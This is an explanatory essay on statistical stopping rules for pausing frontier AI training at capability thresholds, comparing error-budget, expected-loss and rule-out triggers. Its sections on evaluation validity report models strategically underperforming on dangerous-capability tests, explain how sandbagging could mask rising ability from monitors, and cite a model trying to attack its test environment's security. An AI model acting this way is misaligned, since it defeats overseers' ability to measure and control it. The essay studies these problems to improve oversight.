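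In any case, the evidence was too ambiguous for a simple rule. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that scores on an index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval includes 2, a test whose null hypothesis is that the pace has not doubled would give no alarm, but the rule-out standard would require the developer to act because a doubling cannot be excluded.

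The result depended more on how the data were analysed and how much of the acceleration was credited to AI than on sampling error. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Counting only that share of the increase lowers the estimate from 1.9 to roughly 1.7, further below the threshold. A stopping rule's error budget covers sampling error, but it does not determine which index to use or how to divide the credit between AI and people. The influence of those choices on the result is the best argument for judgement in the whole dispute.

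Outsiders can't check how well METR made the choices. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and say where they relied on redacted material.

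A trial committee also keeps results secret, but only until the trial ends, when the investigators normally publish them. METR's evidence has no set release date. METR also resembled the committee's statistician more than the committee, because it had no authority to stop anything.

### Does discretion favour continuing?

The main objection to judgement is that the people exercising it usually gain from continuing training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as describing a business plan built on using AI to create better AI, and as warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it did not do so. Anthropic's own leaders decide whether the threshold for AI-accelerated research has been reached, and on that reading the threshold marks both a danger and a commercial success.

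Anthropic's risk reports give the objection some support. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report. Readers of the public report would have learned that the threshold had not been met, but not how close the estimate was to it.

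In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In an earlier review (2026), published in May, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR gave little weight to a staff survey that Anthropic had cited, partly because of the survey's sample size and how its questions were framed. In both cases, Anthropic's judgement allowed work to continue, and METR thought the evidence was weaker than Anthropic had suggested.

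Other decisions went against the companies' commercial interests. OpenAI restricted work on Astra before it had established that the model met the Critical threshold. Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model until at least January 2027, and its chief executive insisted, Lotz reports, that no security incident or credible concern of one had prompted the delay. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone. Companies using their own judgement can evidently pause when no written trigger requires it. These few cases don't show how often they fail to pause when they need to, since a company has little reason to announce such failures.

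Defenders of judgement reply that a rigid rule only moves discretion elsewhere. A company that can't ignore a boundary can still rewrite it, choose an easier test or redefine the threshold. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, and OpenAI has begun to revise its own rules. But some revisions are improvements, because early rules rest on poor guesses about later models.

The reply is correct about rules that a developer can change at will, but it doesn't show that open discretion is any better. Outsiders can compare a rewritten rule with the earlier version, whereas a holistic judgement can become more lenient from one model to the next without any document changing. Much of the problem would disappear if changes to a threshold took effect only from the next training run, because nobody could then loosen the rule for a run after seeing its score.

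Whether discretion improves on a rule depends on which alarms people dismiss. In the earlier example of 200 tested models, 10 had crossed the threshold, and the test gave about 8 correct alarms and 9 or 10 false ones. A well-informed board that dismissed four in five of the false alarms and one in five of the correct ones would leave about 6 justified pauses and 2 needless ones. A board that dismissed half of all alarms because pauses are expensive would leave 4 justified pauses and about 5 needless ones. The share of pauses that were justified would be about the same as if every alarm led to a pause, but the board would miss 6 of the 10 crossings instead of 2.

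### Authority outside the company

Formal independence inside a company can be weaker than it looks. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its public mission. OpenAI's non-profit parent has a formally stronger position. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says that after the company's restructuring the non-profit kept total control only over the narrow domain of safety and security, and that it must answer for decisions including how quickly OpenAI resumed training.

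Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that one developer's test result should bind its competitors as well. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses further training of that model and work on similar ones.
3. Other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models too.
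4. During the pause, the developer contains and studies the model and puts safety precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only once it meets certain safety thresholds.

The pause would also cover deployment, access to similar models already in use and the publication of related research. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, in which developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, accept the findings of a shared auditor, or be required by law to pause. Agreements between competitors may breach antitrust law, though having an auditor pass on the warnings might avoid part of that problem.

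Coordinated pausing addresses the objection that a company which pauses alone merely loses ground. It also makes both detections and false alarms more likely, because five developers each testing a similar model once is equivalent to one developer testing five times with fresh tasks. Each false alarm would stop five companies instead of one, so participants would need either a stricter score threshold or a quick retest before the notice goes out.

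Alaga and Schuett do not set a danger threshold, and they call setting one among the hardest parts of the scheme. They want a high threshold because pausing is so intrusive, but they also want to avoid missing dangerous models. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but this was easy to agree with because "sufficiently" was not given a number.

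*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes giving the first decision to a regulator, under a system based on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of compute would need a Training Authorization before starting. The application would include a timeline, proof of security measures and estimates of how the model's capabilities would progress. The regulator would monitor the training. After training, the developer would have to meet a list of requirements before legally deploying the model.

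A regulator that can authorise a training run could also be given the power to suspend it, and the forecasts in the developer's application would be a useful trigger. Suppose a developer forecasts a 10% pass rate at the third checkpoint, and the model passes 16 of 100 tasks. If the forecast were right, a score of 16 or more would occur only 4% of the time. The model would still be below a 20% danger threshold, but its developer would no longer understand how fast it was improving. Pausing then would be earlier than waiting for the model to reach the threshold. Developers could inflate their forecasts to avoid a pause, so the regulator would need to reject applications with forecasts close to the threshold.

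Approval has its own difficulties. *Certified Safe* lists the lack of reliable experiments for demonstrating safety and the risk that companies will use uncertified models internally. That risk has become more serious as developers use their strongest models for their own research.

### A default that needs reasons to overrule

A compromise is to let a preset boundary pause the run by default and allow a board of named people to overrule it in writing. The board could pause a run below the boundary without giving reasons, because it is there to act on evidence that the rule's designers did not foresee. To continue a run above the boundary, it would have to explain what it knew that the designers did not, such as a grading error that counted wrong answers as successes. The cost of the pause would not be a valid reason, because the designers already took it into account when they set the boundary.

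The run should stay paused while the board writes its reasons. The time needed to carry out a pause is no longer much of an obstacle. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, and that is designed to stop the output if the system itself fails. Reaching the decision takes longer, but if the run pauses by default, no one has to decide at the moment of the alarm.

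Written reasons mean little if nobody has to answer for them. McKee argues in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that companies give control away one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to refuse. McKee proposes a named person for every consequential decision, a supervisor with authority to stop the system, and published figures comparing the time taken to build a system with the time taken to check it. For a stopping boundary, this would mean that one identifiable executive signs each decision to overrule it and that an outside body receives a copy before training resumes. The permission should also expire at the next look, so that the executive has to use new results to justify continuing.

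A determined company could still find plausible reasons to overrule every alarm, but it would leave a record that outsiders could check. Testers could use fresh tasks to remeasure every checkpoint where the company overruled an alarm, and publish how often the model had crossed the threshold. This record would take years to become informative, because even if the first ten overruled alarms all proved false, the true share of mistaken decisions could still be as high as 26%.

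## How false alarms trade against missed crossings in one worked example

Several of these rules differ widely in practice when applied to the same test. Suppose a developer tests five checkpoints during a run, each with 100 fresh pass-or-fail tasks, and sets the capability threshold at a true success rate of 10%. Suppose also that the tasks are independent, which is a generous assumption. Three of the rules then each reduce to a single number, the count of successes at which the developer pauses.

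### Three triggers for one test

The exact binomial formula already used for the rule-out standard gives the chance of each score. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies the same formula to factories that accept or reject a batch of goods by counting the defects in a sample. A sampling plan's operating characteristic (OC) curve plots the chance of accepting a batch against the defect rate. Here a success at a dangerous task takes the place of a defect.

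The developer regards a 5% success rate as safe and allows a model at that rate a 5% chance of a false alarm over five looks, or 1.02% at each look. Such a model has a 1.15% chance of scoring 11 or more, which is above the per-look limit, and a 0.43% chance of scoring 12 or more, so the developer pauses training at a score of 12 or more.

As in the earlier example, a safe model succeeds on 5% of tasks and a dangerous one on 10%, the prior probability of a crossing is 5%, and a missed crossing is 50 times as bad as a needless pause. To minimize expected loss, the developer pauses if the model succeeds on 6 or more tasks.

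Under the 95% rule-out standard, the developer continues training only if a score that low or lower would have less than a 5% chance at a true rate of 10%. At that rate, a score of 5 or lower has a 5.8% chance and a score of 4 or lower has a 2.4% chance, so the developer continues at 4 or lower and pauses at 5 or higher.

By the same formula, a model that stays at 5% has a 0.616 probability of scoring 5 or lower at any one look, which avoids a pause under the expected-loss rule. The probability of avoiding a pause at all five looks is 0.616⁵, or 0.089, so the chance of at least one needless pause is 91.1%.

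| True success rate | Error budget (pause at 12) | Expected loss (pause at 6) | Rule-out (pause at 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *At least one needless pause in five looks* | | | |
| 2% | under 0.001% | 7.5% | 23.0% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 91.1% | 98.4% |
| 7% | 21.4% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 8% | 41.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| *Training continues after one look* | | | |
| 10% | 70.3% | 5.8% | 2.4% |

No trigger in the table keeps both false alarms and missed crossings low. The error-budget rule almost never pauses a model at 5%, but at any one look it misses a model at the threshold seven times in ten. The other two rules seldom miss a model at the threshold, but they would pause nearly every run that stayed at 5%.

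The rules give different decisions for scores from 5 to 11. The rule-out standard pauses training at a score of 5, even though that score is 5.3 times as likely at a true rate of 5% as at 10%. The error budget lets training continue at a score of 11, but that score is nearly 17 times as likely at 10% as at 5%.

The 5% error budget also doesn't cover every model below the threshold. A model at 8% has not crossed the threshold, so pausing it is a false alarm, and the chance of one is 42%. To keep false alarms within 5% for every model up to the threshold, the developer would have to pause at 18, and would then miss a model at 14% five times out of six at a single look. This is why the developer sets the budget against a rate well below the threshold.

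### A run that passes the threshold

Few models stay at one rate throughout training. Suppose instead that the true rates at the five checkpoints are 2%, 4%, 8%, 14% and 22%, so the model crosses the threshold between the third and fourth checkpoints.

Under the error-budget rule, the chances of continuing after each of the first three looks are almost 1, 0.999 and 0.897. Their product is 0.897, so the chance of pausing before the crossing is 10.3%. At the fourth look, a model at 14% scores 12 or more with probability 0.759, so the chance of first pausing there is 0.897 × 0.759 = 0.681. The same steps give the other figures.

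| When the developer first pauses | Error budget | Expected loss | Rule-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing | 10.3% | 86.0% | 94.6% |
| At the first look after it (14%) | 68.1% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| At the second look after it (22%) | 21.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| Never | 0.1% | almost nil | almost nil |

Most of the early pauses come at the third look, where the expected-loss rule leads to a pause in 64% of runs, compared with 22% at the first two looks combined. A pause at the third look counts as a false alarm because the model's success rate is still 8%, below the 10% threshold. But the third look is also the last chance to pause before the crossing. If the log-odds of success rise steadily between the third and fourth checkpoints, the model passes 10% about two-fifths of the way between them, so even an alarm at the fourth look comes after the model has trained above the threshold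 for the remaining three-fifths.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) accounts for this problem with early alerts, which Google may move if progress makes the "safety buffer" too small. Under that approach, the pause at 8% would be a success. A fair count of errors should distinguish it from a pause at 2%, which the rule-out standard produces at the first look in 5% of runs.

The average delay after a crossing can also be misleading, because it leaves out runs where the alarm came before the crossing. In the runs that are counted, the rule-out standard nearly always detects the crossing at the first look, but these are only 5% of its runs. The error-budget rule takes 1.24 looks on average, with 90% of its runs counted.

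Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model the delay without any false alarms. They arrange tests by the severity of the danger each can detect, and take the most severe danger the model has demonstrated as the estimate of its ability. The estimate can be too low but never too high. If y\* is the threshold, y the model's true level and r(u) the sensitivity of the tests at level u, the chance of having detected the crossing is

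1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y\* to y

The chance of detection is zero at the threshold and grows as the model moves past it. Detection has a 63% chance if the integral is 1 and a 95% chance if it is 3. This detection model suits a task where one success proves the ability, such as a working attack on a hardened system. It leaves out the lucky scores that cause false alarms when the threshold is a success rate.

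### The same test with 1,000 tasks

A larger test reduces the effect of chance. With 1,000 tasks at each look, the same three calculations give triggers of 68, 72 and 85.

The error budget sets the threshold at 68 successes. A model with a 5% success rate has a 0.74% chance of scoring 68 or more, while its 1.06% chance of scoring 67 or more is slightly over the budget. Under the expected-loss rule, the odds of a crossing start at 1 to 19 and have to end above 1 to 50, which takes at least 72 successes. The rule-out standard requires a score of 84 or lower, because a model with a 10% success rate has a 4.85% chance of scoring that low, and its chance of scoring 85 or lower is above 5%.

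| True success rate | Error budget (pause at 68) | Expected loss (pause at 72) | Rule-out (pause at 85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *At least one needless pause in five looks* | | | |
| 2% | almost nil | almost nil | almost nil |
| 5% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 0.001% |
| 7% | 99% | 93% | 18% |
| 8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 83% |
| *Training continues after one look* | | | |
| 10% | 0.02% | 0.09% | 4.9% |

The trade-off between false alarms and missed crossings almost disappears for models at 5% or below. All three rules rarely pause training for these models, and each catches a model at 10% at least 95% of the time.

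At a true rate of 7%, the rules still disagree in the larger test, and the strictest has become the most lenient. Going from 100 to 1,000 tasks raises the chance of a needless pause from 21% to 99% under the error budget, and lowers it from over 99.9% to 18% under the rule-out standard. This happens because both rules require clear evidence to reject their null hypothesis, and a larger test can give clear evidence of a smaller difference. Under the error budget, the developer continues unless the rate is clearly above 5%, so the trigger falls towards 5% of the tasks as the test grows. Under the rule-out standard, the developer pauses unless the rate is clearly below 10%, so the trigger rises towards 10%. The expected-loss trigger settles at about 7.2%, where the evidence supports rates of 5% and 10% equally.

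Whether the rule-out standard is the more cautious choice therefore depends on the size of the test. In the run that climbs from 2% to 22%, the developer with 1,000 tasks would pause before the crossing 93% of the time under the error budget and 30% under the rule-out standard. Under either rule, the developer would almost certainly pause by the fourth look.

The developer can limit both false alarms and missed crossings with fewer than 1,000 tasks. Under NIST's method, the developer fixes two points on the curve and solves for the sample size and the cutoff together. One point sets the "producer's risk", the chance of rejecting a good batch (here, a needless pause), and the other sets the "consumer's risk", the chance of accepting a bad one (here, a miss). If the developer allows a 5% chance of a needless pause over five looks when the model's true success rate is 5%, and a 5% chance of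 a miss at one look when the rate is 10%, it needs about 425 tasks, with a pause at 33 successes.

That is an ordinary size for a set of questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* examines eight published test suites, which have between 250 and 2,100 items each. A test of that size would be expensive for AI agents, because at $200 a task, five looks would cost $425,000.

### Between clearly safe and dangerous

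Models between 5% and 10% have not crossed the threshold, but neither of the risks specified in that design applies to them. The developer can narrow this gap only by running a much larger test.

| Rate treated as safe | Tasks needed at each look |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 425 |
| 8% | about 3,200 |
| 9% | about 13,500 |

The last two figures come from a normal approximation. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, a guide to acceptance testing, warns that ignoring the gap between the two rates gives a flawed view of the risk.

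A real model's results can stay inconclusive for a long time. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in its biological tests. Its models passed most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those passes did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. More tasks would not have settled whether the risk was high, because the doubt was about what the test results implied about risk.

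In the worked example, the middle zone matters most when a run slows down there. A model that passes through 7% on its way to 22% will soon set off every alarm anyway, so an early pause causes little disruption that a later one would not. If a model levels off at 7%, the developer will keep pausing a run that never becomes dangerous by the developer's definition.

### What a monitor that may stop at any time would change

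The developer could instead keep a running score of the evidence for a 10% success rate over a 5% rate. Each success doubles the score, each failure multiplies it by 0.947, and training pauses when it reaches 20. After the first 100 tasks, a pause also takes 12 successes under this rule. After 400 tasks, it takes 33 in total, because the earlier results still count.

The monitor is quicker to flag a model that sits at the threshold. At a steady 10%, it raises the alarm after roughly 160 tasks on average, whereas separate looks with a trigger of 12 take about 340 because results don't carry over from one look to the next. The developer can also respond to a near miss, such as a score of 11. Under the fixed plan, training would continue, but with the monitor the developer can immediately run another 50 tasks on the same checkpoint and still stay within the limit on false alarms.

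The monitor does worse on the run that climbs from 2% to 22%. By the end of the fourth look, the model has on average succeeded on 28 of 400 tasks, five short of an alarm, because the low scores at 2% and 4% offset the later evidence. The monitor would have raised the alarm by then only about 20% of the time, compared with 78% for separate looks. The developer would need about 175 tasks at the fourth checkpoint, instead of 100, for the average evidence there to reach the alarm threshold. A CUSUM discards the deficit from the early low scores, but the boundary that guarantees a 5% false-alarm budget over 500 tasks is so high that a CUSUM would also often not raise the alarm until the fifth look. A boundary set by simulation would be lower.

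*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, says that the power lost to this freedom depends on how well the bet matches the true effect and on how long monitoring continues. For most of the run in this example, the true rate is far from the 10% the bet was designed for. Armitage's encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* explains that Wald's two-sided test usually takes longest when the true rate lies between the two hypotheses. Near 7.2%, the evidence drifts neither up nor down, so a monitor could run for a long time without a clear answer.

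The developer could use both methods. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* recommends planned boundaries for their power and an e-process as a record that stays valid if the plan changes. The trigger of 12 uses only 2.1 percentage points of the 5% false-alarm budget. The remaining 2.9 points would allow a second alarm when the e-process reaches about 35.

### Which models to protect, and from which error

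Much of the gap between the triggers of 12, 6 and 5 comes from the choice of 5% as the safe rate, rather than from disagreement about caution. If all sides agreed to set the safe rate at 2%, the error-budget trigger on the 100-task test would fall from 12 to 7, and the expected-loss trigger would fall from 6 to 5. The rule-out trigger would stay at 5 because it doesn't depend on the safe rate. The largest difference between the triggers would then be two successes instead of seven. Under the new error-budget trigger, a model with a 2% success rate would have a 2.0% chance of a needless pause over five looks, and the chance of missing a model with a 10% success rate would drop from 70% to 12%.

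A good argument for the lower rate is that a model at 5% is one doubling away from the threshold, and the model in the example doubled its rate between each of the first three looks. CSIS cites a May 2026 AISI finding that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can complete alone had been doubling every few months, although task length is not a success rate and growth across models may not match growth within one run. But a developer whose models usually level off at 5% would pause almost every run under the lower triggers, and might soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

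The rest of the disagreement is about which error is worse. With a prior of 5% and safe and dangerous rates of 5% and 10%, each trigger is best only for some range of losses.

| Trigger on the 100-task test | How many times as bad a missed crossing must be |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| 6 | 48 to 101 |
| 5 | 101 to 213 |

A developer that pauses at 12 is therefore acting as if a missed crossing were about as bad as a needless pause. If the two are equally bad, a trigger of 12 has an expected loss at one look of 0.04 times the harm of a needless pause, compared with 0.37 for a trigger of 6 and 0.54 for a trigger of 5. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the expected loss rises to 1.76 for a trigger of 12, compared with 0.51 for a trigger of 6, 0.60 for a trigger of 5 and 0.95 for an automatic pause.

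*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that in studies of whether AI helps people do harm, a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. It recommends at least 95% power for the smallest effect that matters, together with lenient corrections for multiple tests. Lenient corrections alone would not be enough here. Even if the developer dropped the correction for five looks and paused at 10 instead of 12, a model at the threshold would still get through a look 45% of the time. Requiring 95% power would reduce missed crossings far more, because the developer would have to run a test several times as large.

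## Whether test results track what the model can do

All of these calculations assume that a model's success rate in a test is the rate at which it could succeed if someone seriously tried to use it. The two rates can differ because of random error or systematic error. Random error comes from luck in the choice of tasks and in the model's answers, and it shrinks as testers run more trials. Systematic error biases every trial in the same direction, so running more trials does not reduce it.

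A larger test can even make systematic error more harmful. Suppose the capability threshold is a 20% success rate and the model's true rate is 30%, but the testers' prompts elicit only 60% of the successes it is capable of, so its measured rate is 18%. The table shows how two developers, both testing at the 5% level, would treat this model at a single look. One pauses only on evidence that the model is above the threshold, and the other uses the rule-out standard.

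| Tasks | Chance that the first developer pauses | Chance that the second gives an all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 45% |
| 10,000 | almost nil | over 99.9% |

With better prompts, the first developer would catch this model 70% of the time on 100 tasks. The second developer believes that a dangerous model has at most a 5% chance of getting an all-clear. The real chance is higher, and it increases with the number of tasks, because a larger test gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

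### Ability that the test does not bring out

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or extra training. Time for this is often short. Bova and colleagues note that when METR tested an early version of OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it expected its results to underestimate the model's ability, partly because it had little time to improve the software that let the model act as an agent.

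Safety training can also lower a score by making the model refuse tasks it can do. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set that tries to extract forbidden help with hacking. A model that could do 40% of the tasks in a capability test would score only 3.4% if it refused them at that rate. OpenAI avoided this problem by publishing Astra's results with the wider access it plans for defensive security work, instead of the default settings.

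Even a thorough test covers only the tools and training that exist at the time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models that predicted text equally well after pre-training, scores on a general index of capabilities rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). Most of that gain probably came from later training. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, scores on Anthropic's own index also rose, from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the two models predicted text about equally well.

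This matters especially for tests during pre-training, because the checkpoint has not yet had the reinforcement learning that will make the finished model more capable. Testers can give a copy of the checkpoint some of that training before testing it. This makes testing more expensive, but without it the score is weak evidence of what the model will be able to do a few weeks later.

### Leaked tasks and perfect scores

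Contamination means that test tasks or their solutions were in the training data. It usually raises the score, the opposite of weak elicitation, because the model can repeat an answer it could not have worked out. Suppose a model's true success rate is 10%, but 20 of the 100 tasks have leaked and it passes 90% of those. Its average score is 26, and it has about a 30% chance of reaching the alarm score of 28. If the test had 1,000 tasks and the same share had leaked, a false alarm would be almost certain.

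A developer that suspects test questions have leaked into the training data has a plausible reason to dismiss any high score, including a correct one. This is a greater danger than the false alarms that contamination can cause.

OpenAI faced this choice when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the benchmark of known flaws that may have leaked. OpenAI built the newer set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded on this set much more often than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which is better evidence than any score because it can't have memorised published solutions to them.

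The new set reduced the systematic error but increased the random error. If a model succeeds on 10 of 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 27% to 73%. That is narrow enough to show a large improvement, but too wide to tell whether the model has crossed a threshold in the middle of the range. OpenAI was right not to rely on this set alone, and the expert-led assessments gave it a different kind of evidence.

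Even without a leak, a test can't show how much better the next model is once it is saturated, meaning that models pass nearly all of it. It can still trigger an alarm if the threshold is low enough, but it no longer helps to forecast the next crossing. Anthropic's quick biological tests reached a similar point. When this happens, developers need harder tasks, which take longer to build and cost more to run.

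### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell that they are being tested, and some perform worse on purpose. Bova and colleagues cite tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI behaviour, in which models strategically underperformed on evaluations of dangerous abilities.

This error is harder to correct than poor prompting because it may grow with the model's ability. Suppose a model's true success rate rises from 20% to 30% and then 40% over three checkpoints, while the share of that rate captured by the test falls from 60% to 40% and then 30%. The measured rate is 12% every time. A developer would see a plateau while the true rate doubled, and neither a growth curve nor a change detector could reveal the increase from the measured rates.

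The same doubt applies to tests of how a model behaves. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. Testers can make tests look more like ordinary work, or briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. A jump would show that the first score was too low, while no jump would reduce the doubt without removing it.

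### When 100 trials are worth 18

Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent trials. Survey statisticians measure how much information this costs by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of attempts at each task and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results on the same task. A ρ of 0 means that results on the same task are no more alike than results on different tasks, and a ρ of 1 means that every attempt at a given task has the same result. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials. For ten tasks attempted ten times each with ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 100 trials are equivalent to about 18 independent ones.

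| Tasks | Attempts at each | Total trials | Worth, if ρ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 67 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 33 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |

The last row shows that 900 more attempts at the same ten tasks add only about as much information as two more independent trials. This random error behaves much like a systematic one, because it shrinks only if the testers write new tasks. A developer that ignored it could badly misjudge its error rates. A model exactly at the 20% threshold that attempts ten tasks ten times each has about a 20% chance of succeeding 28 or more times, compared with 3.4% for 100 independent tasks.

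Different tasks can also resemble each other. The 20 flaws in OpenAI's new set all come from one piece of software, V8, so they are a better sample of V8's flaws than of flaws in well-protected systems generally. If results within one piece of software had a correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 4.8, and the 20 flaws would provide about as much evidence about other systems as four independent flaws.

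### When tests for severe dangers are scarce

Bova and colleagues' 2024 detection model also shows what happens when developers have too few hard tests. It places every danger on a single scale of severity, y, and estimates an AI model's ability as the most severe danger that the AI model has demonstrated. Tests at severity y have sensitivity r(y), and an AI model never passes a test for a danger beyond its true level.

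Let F(y) be the chance that this estimate is y or lower. The estimate is exactly y if every more severe test fails, which has probability F(y), and a test at y succeeds, which happens at rate r(y). The probability density of the estimate is therefore r(y)F(y), so log F grows at the rate r(y). Integrating r from the threshold y\* to the model's true level gives the chance of missing the crossing as exp(−∫ r(u) du), which is 1 minus the chance of detection in the worked example.

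In the simplest example, the danger scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and the tests are equally sensitive at every level. Bova and colleagues compare strong tests with tests a quarter as sensitive. Their results fit sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 per unit of danger. They then suppose that evaluators lacked the resources to build tests for severe dangers, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The table gives the chance that testers still haven't detected the threshold crossing when the model reaches level 10, and the average delay when they do detect it.

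| Tests | Missed, strong tests | Delay | Missed, weak tests | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally sensitive at every level | under 0.01% | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 |
| Scarce above level 6 | about 9% | just under 0.5 | about 41% | 1.27 |

The weak tests' chance of missing the crossing rises from about 10% to 40%, because a model that gets past level 6 undetected will probably stay undetected. The average delay also falls, but only because detections that would have come late are now misses. If the threshold is above the level where good tests run out, the chance of a miss exceeds 80% for both sets of tests.

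If sensitivity stays constant at k, the estimate eventually falls about 1/k below the model's true level. This gap is half a unit for the strong tests and two units for the weak ones, so the estimate from the weak tests would average 5 only when the model had reached about level 7.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests around the threshold and tests just beyond the models' current level. With tests only around the threshold, developers would see no trend before the crossing and might wrongly conclude that it was far away. If they tested only just beyond the current level, errors would build up from one estimate to the next. Bova and colleagues also warn that competition can lead developers to cut spending on new tests after a good start, so that the estimates stay accurate for a while and then fail suddenly near the threshold.

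The numbers are illustrative, and the formula is optimistic because it treats failures on different tests as independent. Poor elicitation can make an AI model fail all of them together. If there were a 20% chance of such a shared fault, even the strong tests would miss at least 20% of crossings. Bova and colleagues also could not work out r(y) from the results that Apollo Research and METR had published, so nobody can yet use their mathematical model to calculate a real miss rate.

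They left extensions to later work, including lucky passes, combinations of dangers, and an upper limit on what a model can do. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's 2026 test for absence addresses a version of the upper-limit problem for a single success rate, but not for a whole scale of dangers.

### Setting the alarm below the danger level

A safety buffer, the gap between the alarm threshold and the level the developer considers dangerous, can allow for weak elicitation as well as for capability growth between tests. Mowshowitz proposed this in an early commentary, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Mowshowitz argued that even the most skilled testers cannot bring out everything that internet users will after release, so developers should set their thresholds low enough to allow for the difference.

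A buffer works if the developer knows the size of the gap. The earlier model has a true success rate of 30%, and the dangerous level is 20%. If the developer knows that the tests bring out 60% of a model's successes, it knows that a true rate of 20% will appear as 12%, so it sets the threshold at 12%. The alarm score on 100 tasks then falls from 28 to 19. With a measured rate of 18%, the model's chance of triggering the alarm at one look rises from 1% to 44%. But if the tests bring out only 30% of its successes, the measured rate is 9% and the chance of an alarm is 0.1%. The model would have to reach a true rate of 40%, twice the dangerous level, before its measured rate reached the lowered threshold.

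The developer could also protect against that case by lowering the threshold to 6%. But if its elicitation was good, it would then start pausing models at less than a third of the dangerous level. No fixed buffer can cover every possible gap and still let safe models through.

Measuring the gap between test results and what the model can do is more useful than guessing a generous buffer. A developer could give a second team much more time and money to test the same checkpoint, and retest old checkpoints whenever better tools appear. If retesting had never raised an old checkpoint's score by more than half, the developer would have some basis for a buffer that allows scores to double. This record would be much less useful for a new model that hides its abilities, because the gap would no longer depend only on the testers' skill.

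### Perplexity as a threshold

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should use perplexity, which doesn't require test tasks, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that was not in its training data, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss.

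Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. As Kaplan describes the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. A loss limit would thus work like a capability threshold.

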